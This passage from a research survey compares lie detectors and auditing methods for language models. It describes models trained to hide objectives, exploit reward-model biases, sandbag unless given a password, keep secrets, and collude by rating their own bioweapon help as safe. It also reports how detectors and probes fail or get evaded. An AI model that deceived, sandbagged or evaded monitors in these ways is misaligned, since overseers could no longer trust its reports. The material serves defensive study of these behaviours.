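In each case, Kretschmar and colleagues labelled the reply by comparing it with a belief they had established in other conversations. A lie in the second group can therefore be a true statement. If a model believes that B is correct but answers C, it has lied by this definition, even if C is the right answer.

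With full access and the most data, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on the new kinds. On the wrong-choice lies, hidden states did not improve on the eight probability figures:

| Information available to the probe | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.411 | 0.455 | 0.530 |
| Text and eight probability figures | 0.570 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
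| The above and six hidden states | 0.492 | 0.471 | 0.743 |

For Llama and Mistral, the hidden states brought the probes back to about chance. Qwen's small fall is within the range of random variation.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the eight figures describe the model's predictions in a way that depends little on the task. A hidden state contains much more information about the task, including its topic and instructions, so a probe has many more ways to fit features of its training examples that are unrelated to lying. If one of those features is the order to deceive, it will not help the probe detect lies told without such an order.

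Another possible reason is the single-letter format. When a reply is one token long, the average and minimum log-probability are the same and the spread is zero, so these figures mostly measure the model's confidence. A model that is unsure of an answer is also more likely to change it between two settings, and Liars' Bench would label that change as a lie. The probability figures may therefore be detecting guesses. Their advantage on these lies, which is modest except with Qwen, is weak evidence that log-probabilities reveal deception in general.

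Full access gave higher scores than text alone on the other two kinds of lies, but some of those scores are also misleading. On denied knowledge, the probes with full access scored 0.87 for Qwen. Only 47 of Qwen's 2,000 honest replies denied knowing the answer, so a probe could do very well by recognising a denial. When the researchers kept only the denials, the score fell to 0.62. Llama's best result, 0.81, was on false self-descriptions, where the system prompt can again include an instruction to lie.

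More training data did not solve the problem of detecting new kinds of lies. At full access, the average score on them was 0.695 with 100 transcripts, 0.701 with 300 and 0.668 with 3,000. Scores fell for seven of the eleven combinations of model and test set, and rose for the other four. Past a few hundred examples, the probes seem mostly to have learned more about instructed deception.

A much larger detector failed in a similar way. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether their own replies were lies. Training on half of the kinds of lies in the dataset raised the AUROC on those kinds from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, the AUROC levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning it. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and combining more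 varied datasets did not help.

The training transferred only between similar lies. A detector trained on models that denied being able to work with ASCII (text-based) images also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose. In both cases the model pretended to be unable to do something. A detector trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. These detectors could adjust the model's own processing, which gave them far more capacity than Goyal and colleagues' probes. Too little access or capacity is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the failure.

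### Asking a model to read the text

When researchers cannot train on examples of the lies they are looking for, asking the model simple questions often works better than using probes. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared the two at Anthropic in five settings, using public versions of Claude and versions trained to lie or hide something. Detectors could learn from unrelated true and false statements, but not from labelled examples from those settings. Asking the model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Asking a version fine-tuned to be more honest raised this to 0.88. Probes for truth, which need white-box access, did worse than both.

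A language model already has a broad understanding of what a lie is, whereas a new probe learns this only from its training examples. Hopkins and colleagues found that the largest model they questioned, Qwen3-235B, detected its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without any fine-tuning. Models did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. The first wording avoids asking a model to break character.

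These scores may overstate how well the detectors work. In part of the dataset, the system prompt explicitly told the model to lie, and any detector that can read the prompt can easily spot that instruction. GPT-5 also decided the final labels, after reading the cases with extra information, and another large model may agree with GPT-5 because it reads conversations in a similar way.

The ranking of methods differs in other comparisons. Goyal and colleagues cite work by Avi Parrack and colleagues in which white-box probes slightly outperformed black-box detectors. Cooney and colleagues also tested a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published in 2025, training it on activations from simple facts that followed either an honest or a deceptive instruction. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on models trained to deceive. On the trained lies, it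 did worse than both the probe on the question "did you lie?" and the model that read the written reasoning.

The two probes failed for different reasons. The published probe, like the unrelated questions, did little better than chance even when the secret about the user's gender was only in a prompt, so it apparently could not detect that sort of lie. The probe on "did you lie?" scored 0.85 on the prompted secret, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed something the probe depended on. Validating it only on prompted lies would not have revealed this problem.

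Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code that set the published probe's cut-off. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With the error corrected, it caught 73.2 per cent. If one answer in 100 were a lie, about 43 per cent of the corrected probe's alarms would be right.

There is still a good argument for access to activations. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the Deception Team at the research organisation FAR.AI points out that if a model has a secret goal and always denies it, its text may contain no evidence of the goal. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to convincingly deny doing so unless the question came with a password. To lie consistently about this across many situations,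 a model probably has to represent the truth somewhere in its activations.

The team also built a model to check text for danger. It judged almost everything accurately but always rated its own help with biological weapons as safe, recognising its own writing without any label. A simple probe cannot collude in this way because it has no aims of its own. However, the team accepts that probes may generalise less well than language models that read text, and calls for much larger and more varied datasets. The argument for probes rests on the information that activations contain, but the experiments with new kinds of lies show how hard that information is to extract. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training a model against a lie detector may make the model more honest or only better at evading the detector.

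### How anyone knows that the model knew

All these scores depend on labels, which are hard to verify because no one can look up what a model believes. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They first asked each question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure and looked for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the results, about 25 per cent of the labels changed, including 46 per cent of those for one kind of sycophancy. Some models had changed their answers at random, and the original method had counted every change towards the user's opinion as a lie. The researchers write that they have difficulty trusting even their best labels.

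Wrong labels limit what a score can show. Suppose that a perfect detector separates every real lie from every honest reply, but that a share r of the labels in each group is wrong. A pair made up of one reply labelled "lie" and one labelled "honest" has both labels right with probability (1 − r)², and the detector then ranks the pair as the labels require. With probability 2r(1 − r) exactly one label is wrong, so both replies are really of the same kind and the ranking is a coin toss. If both labels are wrong, the ranking counts as an error. Therefore:

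measured AUROC = (1 − r)² + ½ × 2r(1 − r) = 1 − r

If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector would score 0.90. A detector that had learned the labelling mistakes could score higher, so a score such as 0.95 on familiar lies does not necessarily show that the detector works well.

Researchers can show in several ways that a model knew the truth. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, Claude follows instructions written in a simple cipher and then denies knowing about them. Because it also obeys new instructions in the same cipher, it must be able to read them. Training a model to be honest on unrelated material raised the share of honest answers across the five settings from 27 to 52 per cent. The training did not supply the missing facts, so the model must already have had them.

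In a third setting, it was less clear whether the model was lying. Wang and colleagues trained Claude to do mathematics well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password it gave wrong answers, but it may have believed them. To test this, the researchers had the model continue the conversation in the user's place. The simulated user pointed out an error in 77 per cent of the wrong solutions but also in 40 per cent of the correct ones. Such an objection roughly doubles the odds that a solution is wrong, which is far from proof that the model knew its answers were wrong. Hopkins and colleagues note that a model may also be unable to inspect the cause of its own answer. If a model chooses an option because there is a star beside it but gives another reason, it may be making up an explanation without hiding anything.

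Training a model to hold a secret does not guarantee that it believes the secret. Liars' Bench includes a model trained to treat every user as a man while denying that it knows the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues designed new tasks to reveal this assumption, and the model treated the user as a man 49 per cent of the time, well below the rate for their own newer model.

Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity that better training cannot remove. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first show that it believes something else, which already amounts to detecting the lie by another method. They can label only the lies they can establish this way, so every detector's score measures performance on those lies alone. The lies of a model that hides its beliefs everywhere may be harder to detect.

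## Contests to find what a model hides, with different levels of access

Researchers can avoid part of this circularity by planting a secret in a model (a "model organism") and asking people who do not know the secret to find it. This experiment, called an auditing game, can also show how much access helps, because the organisers decide whether contestants see only the model's text or its activations as well.

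### A model that exploits its graders

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams of people a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit systematic biases in reward models, the graders used in training, while concealing that it did so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on a model of this kind.

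*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective, so people can uncover an aim that a model has been trained to hide. But four results are too few to separate the value of a team's access from the skill of its members, and a team cannot repeat the contest once it knows the answer. One clue about the value of access comes from *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which reports that the public copy of the model withstood black-box red-teaming, in which testers tried to draw out the objective through prompts alone.

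In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents to get more attempts at the same game. An agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools solved the game 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts at 13 per cent would include at least one success 43 per cent of the time, so extra attempts alone could explain much of the gain. Because the agents had several kinds of evidence at once, the results do not show whether activations or training data mattered more. This matters to an outsider because a company can grant access to activations without sharing its training data.

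### Fifty-six planted behaviours

AuditBench compares tools more systematically. Sheshadri, Ewart and their team trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional model called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The team planted each behaviour with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. They also trained each model not to confess, either by giving it evasive answers to imitate or, in a tougher version, by also giving it confessions to avoid. Combining these options gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

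The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This standard is generous, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would have to say which one to believe.

The most successful tools exploit the format of a conversation. An auditor can write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue (prefilling), have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue raw text with no chat format. Training a model to keep a secret may mainly affect what it writes as the assistant, so it may reveal more when writing in another role. In the versions that worked best, a second model generated many varied inputs and gave the agent all the results.

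| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Many continuations of raw text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Many messages written as the user | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many prefilled replies | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

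The three best tools all count as black-box because they use only text. But an ordinary chat window does not offer them, so an outside auditor would need an API that allows text in these unusual positions.

White-box tools raised the average success rate on models trained with documents and the milder secrecy method, from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent. On models with the tougher secrecy training, they made the agent slightly worse. Shifting activations towards honesty did the most harm, because models then often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued false leads.

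These figures depend partly on how well the agent uses its tools. When it had to write its own inputs for prefilling or raw-text continuation, it did no better than with chat alone, and it never used raw-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The agent can also fail to follow up a clue in the activations. In a model that cheated on programming tests, sparse autoencoders, which split activations into recognisable features, pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about code.

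The agent had more success with a target that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. It discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. With each of two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 runs.

### Innocent models among the suspects

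Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so auditors could not wrongly flag a model that had none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK's AI Security Institute in which they could make that mistake. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tests, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag. The password made it possible to verify the sandbagging, because a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with it than without it. The red team could also give any model odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the investigators.

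The investigators, a blue team of three or four people, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes for deception. They judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three models that were not sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. With fine-tuning, they caught the sandbagger they had missed, but they still judged only two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

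Black-box methods failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's real answers. When the imitation is good, the mistakes are ones the weaker model would make, so little in the transcripts looks deliberate. Probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests, but the planted double negatives also triggered them.

Fine-tuning a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. It also sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often any method would work because they had only one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round.

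### Three secrets and the ways to extract them

Finding a single fact is a narrower task, and it allows a closer comparison of methods. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

- **A secret word.** The model gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it. The word does not appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from examples of hints.
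- **A coded instruction.** The prompt contains an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The model obeys it, for example by replying in Polish, but will not reveal what it says.
- **The user's gender.** The model gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, and says it does not know the user's gender.

The researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required the knowledge. The models did about as well as models that hadn't been trained on the secret but had it in the prompt.

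A smaller language model then acted as auditor. It saw one exchange and the output of one method, knew what kind of secret to look for, and guessed. The white-box methods included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. The logit lens takes a hidden state from a middle layer, treats it as if it were the final one, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. For sparse autoencoders, the researchers had to choose among many active features, and ranked them by

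score = average activation × log(1 ÷ how often the feature is active in general)

If two features are equally active in an exchange, but one is normally active in a thousandth of all text and the other in half of it, the first scores ten times as high.

When the prompts demanded the secret directly, black-box methods worked best. Prefilling the reply with words such as "My secret is:", or having the model write the user's next message, let the auditor succeed more than 90 per cent of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender. Guessing the gender at random would succeed half the time. White-box methods also improved on reading the exchange alone, but by less. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed its English token. Prefilling worked better when the prompt asked for the word in another language.

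Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model can refuse a direct demand for its secret without using the secret, which may therefore be missing from the activations at that moment. On ordinary requests, where the model needed its secret to answer, white-box information helped the auditor considerably in most settings. The same methods applied to the original, untrained model gave no such help, except with the coded instruction, which that model could already partly read. An auditor with access to activations should therefore record them while the model is doing something that requires the hidden knowledge, not only while questioning the model about it.

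### Aletheia's Quest

In July 2026, outside teams competed to build the best lie detector for models they had not trained. Cadenza Labs announced the competition in *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) and ran it with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research computing service at Northeastern University. Schmidt Sciences supported the competition, and the prizes totalled $50,000. Nine other teams had prepared the lies, and the organisers took their definition of a lie from Liars' Bench.

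The suspects came from three open families, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, and had 27 to 120 billion weights. Some had been fine-tuned to lie in a particular style. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect and consult a smaller trusted model, called the judge. The white-box track added access to activations and output probabilities. Detectors had no internet access and had to process 400 conversations within 30 minutes.

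The research group EleutherAI, which led for most of the month, published an account of its work. These are its average AUROCs and those of some of the organisers' baseline detectors on the two validation sets, called Iris and Notus:

| Detector | Access | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the conversation | Black-box | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | Black-box | 0.59 | 0.55 |
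| Best baseline probe | White-box | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI | Black-box | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI | White-box | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The team SAIN overtook EleutherAI on the last day, with overall scores of about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track, compared with EleutherAI's 0.926 and 0.945. Teams could submit a new detector every half hour and adjust it based on the results, so the validation scores are probably too high for every team. The organisers planned to decide the final places using hidden data.

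EleutherAI's black-box detector mainly checks facts. Its judge first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's final reply. It then rewrites that reply as a list of plain claims, removing persona and emphasis. Finally, it decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive, and repeats the decision with the two options in reverse order to cancel any preference for the option listed first. The white-box version also asks the suspect whether its reply was honest and reads the log-odds of "no" over "yes", which requires only grey-box access. It uses a probe on activations only if the conversation involves software tools and contains no claim that the judge can check.

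The team had good reason to restrict the probe. After the competition, the team tested five probes on 28 sets of examples covering lies, hallucinations, sandbagging and secrets. Each probe worked very well on at least one set but scored significantly below chance on at least one other, rating deceptive replies as more honest than honest ones.

A judge can also detect lies without learning anything about the model being tested. EleutherAI gathered 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the same reply to all of them: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is a lie for the first 60 and true for the rest. Three judge models told the lies from the true replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether a judge could answer the question itself gave a higher AUROC, about 0.82. Language models learn from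 much the same text, so whether one can answer a question is a fair guide to whether another can. This check would not help with information that only the tested model has, or when the tested model can answer far more questions than the judge.

The definition of a lie was also a problem. One reply in Liars' Bench states that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that a deceptive answer will follow for the exercise, and then places the city in Luxembourg. This counts as a lie, although it could hardly mislead anyone. EleutherAI thinks the competition missed more important cases, such as an agent that leaves out what went wrong when reporting on a long task, without stating anything false.

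### Reading activations from a distance

Competitors did not need powerful computers of their own, because the suspect models ran on NDIF's machines. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes this service, which keeps large models loaded and lets many researchers share each copy. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of graphics-card memory, which few university groups have.

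A researcher writes a short program using NNsight, a free software library. The program specifies which parts of the model to read or change and which results to keep. NNsight converts these steps into an intervention graph, a list of operations and the points where they connect to the model's computation, and sends it to NDIF as a text file. The server carries out the operations while the model processes the prompt, and returns only the marked results. In one example, three lines of code increase the activations of three neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B while it processes "The truth is the", and the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". An experiment can change any step of the computation, as long as the change does not depend on something the model computes later.

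Researchers do not have to download the weights, so the method could in principle work for a closed model too, giving them something close to what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. NDIF serves open models because it can get their weights. The owners of the leading commercial models keep the weights secret, and their APIs do not return activations.

An owner would have reasons to hesitate even if it ran the service on its own machines. Log-probabilities alone were enough to reveal the output layers of two OpenAI models, and someone who could read a layer's inputs and outputs for many prompts would have much more to copy from. NNsight also lets users change weights, so the owner would have to restrict what an experiment could do and what it could return. Outsiders would have to trust that the numbers came from the model the owner sells, whereas anyone with the hardware can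 check this for an open model.

### Whether planted secrets are too easy to find

All of these contests depend on planted secrets, and planting may leave marks that ordinary training does not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted training, ranging from 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers compared each model's activations with those of the original model on text that seemed unrelated to the planted training. The differences still revealed the subject of that training, and an AI agent that used them identified its purpose significantly better than agents limited to text. The researchers expect ordinary training to leave much weaker and more scattered traces because it combines many aims and kinds of data.

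Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. In an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word model without unrelated conversations, and white-box methods found the word unrealistically well. They then mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related material. The near-total failure on the secret word comes from this corrected version.

Success also depends on how researchers plant the hidden behaviour. Across all AuditBench tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained with documents and the milder secrecy method, but in only 22.2 per cent on those trained with conversations and the tougher method. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that how a planted model is trained strongly affects how easy it is to interpret. A tool's success on one kind of planted model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another kind, and even weaker evidence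 that it will work on a model with nothing deliberately planted in it.

A planted state can also be harder to find than one that arises on its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the sandbagging directly into the models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself that it should underperform might write out reasoning that a monitor could read, though it might also adapt when investigators tried to stop it.

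Another response is to study concealment that researchers did not create. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses open Chinese models, whose developers train them to avoid or misstate facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer questions on these subjects correctly, so they must know at least some of the facts. The team wrote 90 test questions and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, then used a second model to check them.

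Some of the methods that work on planted secrets also worked here. Prefilling the model's reply and having it continue raw text both brought out more facts, and the second method also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning one small Qwen model on honest answers about unrelated subjects raised the share of facts it revealed over ten attempts from 26 to 73 per cent, although the training did not supply those facts, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

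Having the model write the user's next message, one of the best methods for finding planted secrets, produced less honest answers than ordinary questioning. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped find planted secrets, gave no clear benefit. A ranking based on models with planted secrets would therefore have been wrong about at least one of the leading methods.

Casademunt and colleagues found the false answers easier to detect than they had expected. When they showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, the model judged the answer almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini did. Probes trained much like the one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did about as well on the smaller of two Qwen models and worse on the larger. This suggests that the models represent some of their censored statements as false.

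Censorship is still an imperfect substitute for a state that arises by accident, because the developers trained it in on purpose. The researchers also deliberately favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which may have made the facts easier to extract. They could check the models' replies against a list of correct answers, but no such list exists for an aim that a model has picked up without anyone intending it.

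## Studying an open model in place of a closed one

Most of the probes in the experiments so far ran on open models such as Llama and Qwen, because outsiders cannot record activations from GPT or Gemini. Anyone who applies those findings to a closed model assumes that it works like the open one. An open model studied in place of a closed one is a surrogate. In June 2026, Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested how well 11 language models could serve as surrogates for one another.

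### Four kinds of agreement

The main test was BoolQ, in which a model reads a short passage and answers a question about it with "true" or "false". For each of 3,270 prompts, the researchers recorded ℓ, the log-odds of "true" over "false", which measures the final hidden state along one direction. They then deleted one sentence, recorded the log-odds again, put the sentence back and deleted the next. They did this to the question and the instructions as well as the passage, which made 27,516 deletions for each model. The change caused by a deletion is the sentence's attribution:

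Δℓ = ℓ with the sentence − ℓ without it

Suppose a model's log-odds are 3.0 for the full prompt, 2.8 without the first sentence of the passage and −0.5 without the second. The attributions are 0.2 and 3.5, so the answer depends almost entirely on the second sentence. Another model could also have log-odds of 3.0 for the full prompt but with the two attributions swapped, in which case it would give the same answer for a different reason.

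To compare two models, the researchers used r², the square of the correlation between two lists of numbers. It is 1 if a straight line predicts one list exactly from the other, and 0 if the line is no help. The line can have any slope, so it doesn't matter that log-odds can exceed 30 in GPT-4.1 but stay below 10 in a small Llama model. With s for the stand-in, t for the closed target and m for some internal response, such as attention, the measures are:

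| Measure | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | The two models' answers | r²(ℓₛ, ℓₜ) |
| Attribution fidelity | The effect of each deletion on the two models' answers | r²(Δℓₛ, Δℓₜ) |
| Mechanistic fidelity | The two models' internal responses | r²(mₛ, mₜ) |
| Cross-level fidelity | The stand-in's internal response and the target's attributions | r²(mₛ, Δℓₜ) |

An outsider can calculate prediction and attribution fidelity for any target that provides log-probabilities. Cross-level fidelity also requires the stand-in's activations, and mechanistic fidelity requires activations from both models.

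### The same answer for different reasons

The 11 models were four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four versions of Llama, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers recorded activations from the four Qwen models and the smallest Llama, and used the others through APIs. These are the median results on BoolQ:

| What the researchers compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Answers | 0.718 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
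| Effects of deleting a single word | 0.168 |
| Attention, between open models | 0.904 |
| Size of the change in the final hidden state, between open models | 0.843 |
| Direction of that change relative to the readout direction, between open models | 0.201 |
| An open model's attention and another model's attributions | 0.002 |

Agreement on answers was higher than agreement on their causes for every pair of models. When one model was open and the other closed, median agreement was 0.669 on answers and 0.404 on causes. The same was mostly true of three other tests, which cover logical inference, ambiguous pronouns and school reading exams.

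An attribution fidelity of 0.451 is well above chance but far from perfect. Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position in the prompt, in cases where the correct answer and both models' answers were also the same. An r² of 0.175 remained, mostly because deleting the question lowers any model's confidence in its answer. Closed models give slightly different log-odds on each run, but this noise would still have allowed an r² of at least 0.913.

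### Why attention agreed so well and explained so little

Attention weights set how much information a token takes from each of the tokens before it. The researchers averaged these weights just before the model answered and added them up for each sentence. The results were very similar across the open models, but they barely predicted which sentences drove another model's answer.

One reason is that attention weights are never negative, so a model may give equal attention to a sentence that pushes the answer towards "true" and one that pushes it towards "false". When the researchers compared attention with the size of each sentence's effect, ignoring its direction, r² rose from 0.002 to 0.20. Part of this came from the question, which received the most attention and had the largest effect. Among passage sentences alone, r² was 0.14.

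Models also agree easily when a signal mainly follows the layout of the prompt. Deleting an instruction, for example, moves the final hidden state a long way in every model but hardly changes the answer. This explains much of the 0.843 agreement on the size of the change. Among passage sentences alone, agreement on size fell to 0.599, but the signal better predicted the size of a sentence's effect on another model's answer, with r² rising from 0.108 to 0.425. The brain-scan tasks with poor test-retest reliability had a similar problem.

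Agreement between the models was much lower on the direction in which a deletion moved the hidden state. The paper's main text links this to the low attribution fidelity, but results in an appendix weaken that explanation. Among passage sentences, agreement between open models was 0.394 on attributions but only 0.137 on directions.

Attention patterns are therefore weak evidence that two models reach an answer in the same way. An evaluator who finds matching patterns in two models cannot conclude that the same sentence mattered to both.

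### Separating the prompts by correct answer

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 arises partly from mixing prompts whose correct answer is "true" with prompts whose correct answer is "false". Competent models give mostly positive log-odds on the first kind and mostly negative log-odds on the second. Suppose that the prompts are split evenly between the two kinds, and that two models average +5 on the first and −5 on the second. If each model's log-odds vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 2.5, independently of the other model's, their r² would be 0.64 across all prompts but 0 among prompts with the same correct answer.

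Attributions are less open to this problem because they are differences between two log-odds for the same question, so a constant offset cancels. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each group:

| Prompts | Agreement on answers | Agreement on causes | Pairs with higher agreement on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
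| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models right, "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Both models right, "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

Within each group the gap largely closes, and when both models are right it reverses. The reversal is partly a result of keeping only correct answers, which removes every log-odds value on the wrong side of zero. Correlations tend to fall when the range of values is narrower. The researchers offer this analysis as a diagnostic alongside the main results.

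The claim that models agree on answers but not on reasons is therefore too simple. The figure for causes is more stable, between 0.43 and 0.56 in every group, and leaves about half the variation unexplained. Prediction fidelity over all prompts is still a good way to choose a stand-in, because pairs of models that scored high on it nearly always had high attribution fidelity too (the rank correlation was 0.94).

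Agreement was much lower when the researchers changed the instructions instead of deleting text. They tried ten alternative system prompts on 400 difficult inference questions and compared how each model's log-odds shifted. The average r² between models was 0.092. It was 0.095 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company and agreed on answers at 0.840. Many lie-detection experiments change the instructions, so their results may carry over to closed models less well than the figures for deleted sentences suggest.

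### When a stand-in is informative

An average over thousands of prompts doesn't show where a particular stand-in can be trusted. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a sign that an evaluator could read from the open model alone. They measured how strongly each passage sentence supported the model's own answer:

support = Δℓ if the model answers "true", and −Δℓ if it answers "false"

They then ranked the prompts by their best-supporting sentence and separated the top third from the rest. For 82 per cent of the prompts in the top third, the passage sentence with the largest effect on Qwen 2.5-14B also had the largest effect on GPT-4o. Picking a sentence at random would have been right for 29 per cent of them. In the rest, the two models matched for 47 per cent of the prompts.

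Chance is an easy standard to beat, though. Picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question, without using any model, would have given the right answer 63 per cent of the time. Qwen also beat that rule, but by a smaller margin.

The result held for other models. Across six targets accessed through APIs, Qwen's match rate in the top third was between 76 and 86 per cent, and the smallest Llama's was between 70 and 84 per cent. A typical pair of these targets matched each other on 78 per cent of the prompts in Qwen's top third, so Qwen was about as good a guide as another API model would have been.

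The stand-in's confidence could not replace support, since a model can be very confident without depending on any single sentence. When the researchers ranked the prompts by how sure Qwen was of its answer, the typical match rate was 57 per cent in the top third and 61 per cent in the rest.

The method works mainly for "true" answers, which made up more than 80 per cent of the top third. For prompts in the top third that Qwen answered "false", the match rate was only 53 to 68 per cent. A passage usually states a true answer in one sentence, but a "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, which deleting a sentence can't reveal.

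A more serious weakness is that an evaluator can use the stand-in to explain the target's mistakes only if the stand-in makes them too. An outsider would most like to understand the false answers that only the closed model gives. When Qwen and a target gave the same wrong answer, the match rate in the top third was 66 to 80 per cent. When the target was wrong and Qwen was right, it fell to between 40 and 49 per cent, no better than on the other prompts.

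### Do models converge on the same representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical reason to expect better results from stand-ins. It proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when developers train them on different data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text would be shadows from which different models recover the same world. The paper argues that models converge because those with many tasks have fewer suitable representations to choose from, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

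Some of the evidence comes from model stitching, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned conversion. If the combined network still performs well, the two original networks must have represented their input in compatible ways. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another.

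Their best-known test compares language models with vision models. It uses images from Wikipedia and their captions, giving the image to one model and the caption to the other. For each item, the researchers find the k other items whose hidden states are most similar in each model, then count how many appear on both lists:

alignment = average number of shared neighbours ÷ k

More capable language models aligned better with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. With the usual settings of 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, chance would give about 0.01, so the models agree far more than unrelated ones would but still differ on more than eight neighbours out of ten. The paper leaves open whether this is strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

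Later work disputes how much the models share. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that similarity scores can rise simply because models get bigger. Longer hidden states produce more chance similarity, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and measured how far the real score exceeded the scores from the shuffled pairs.

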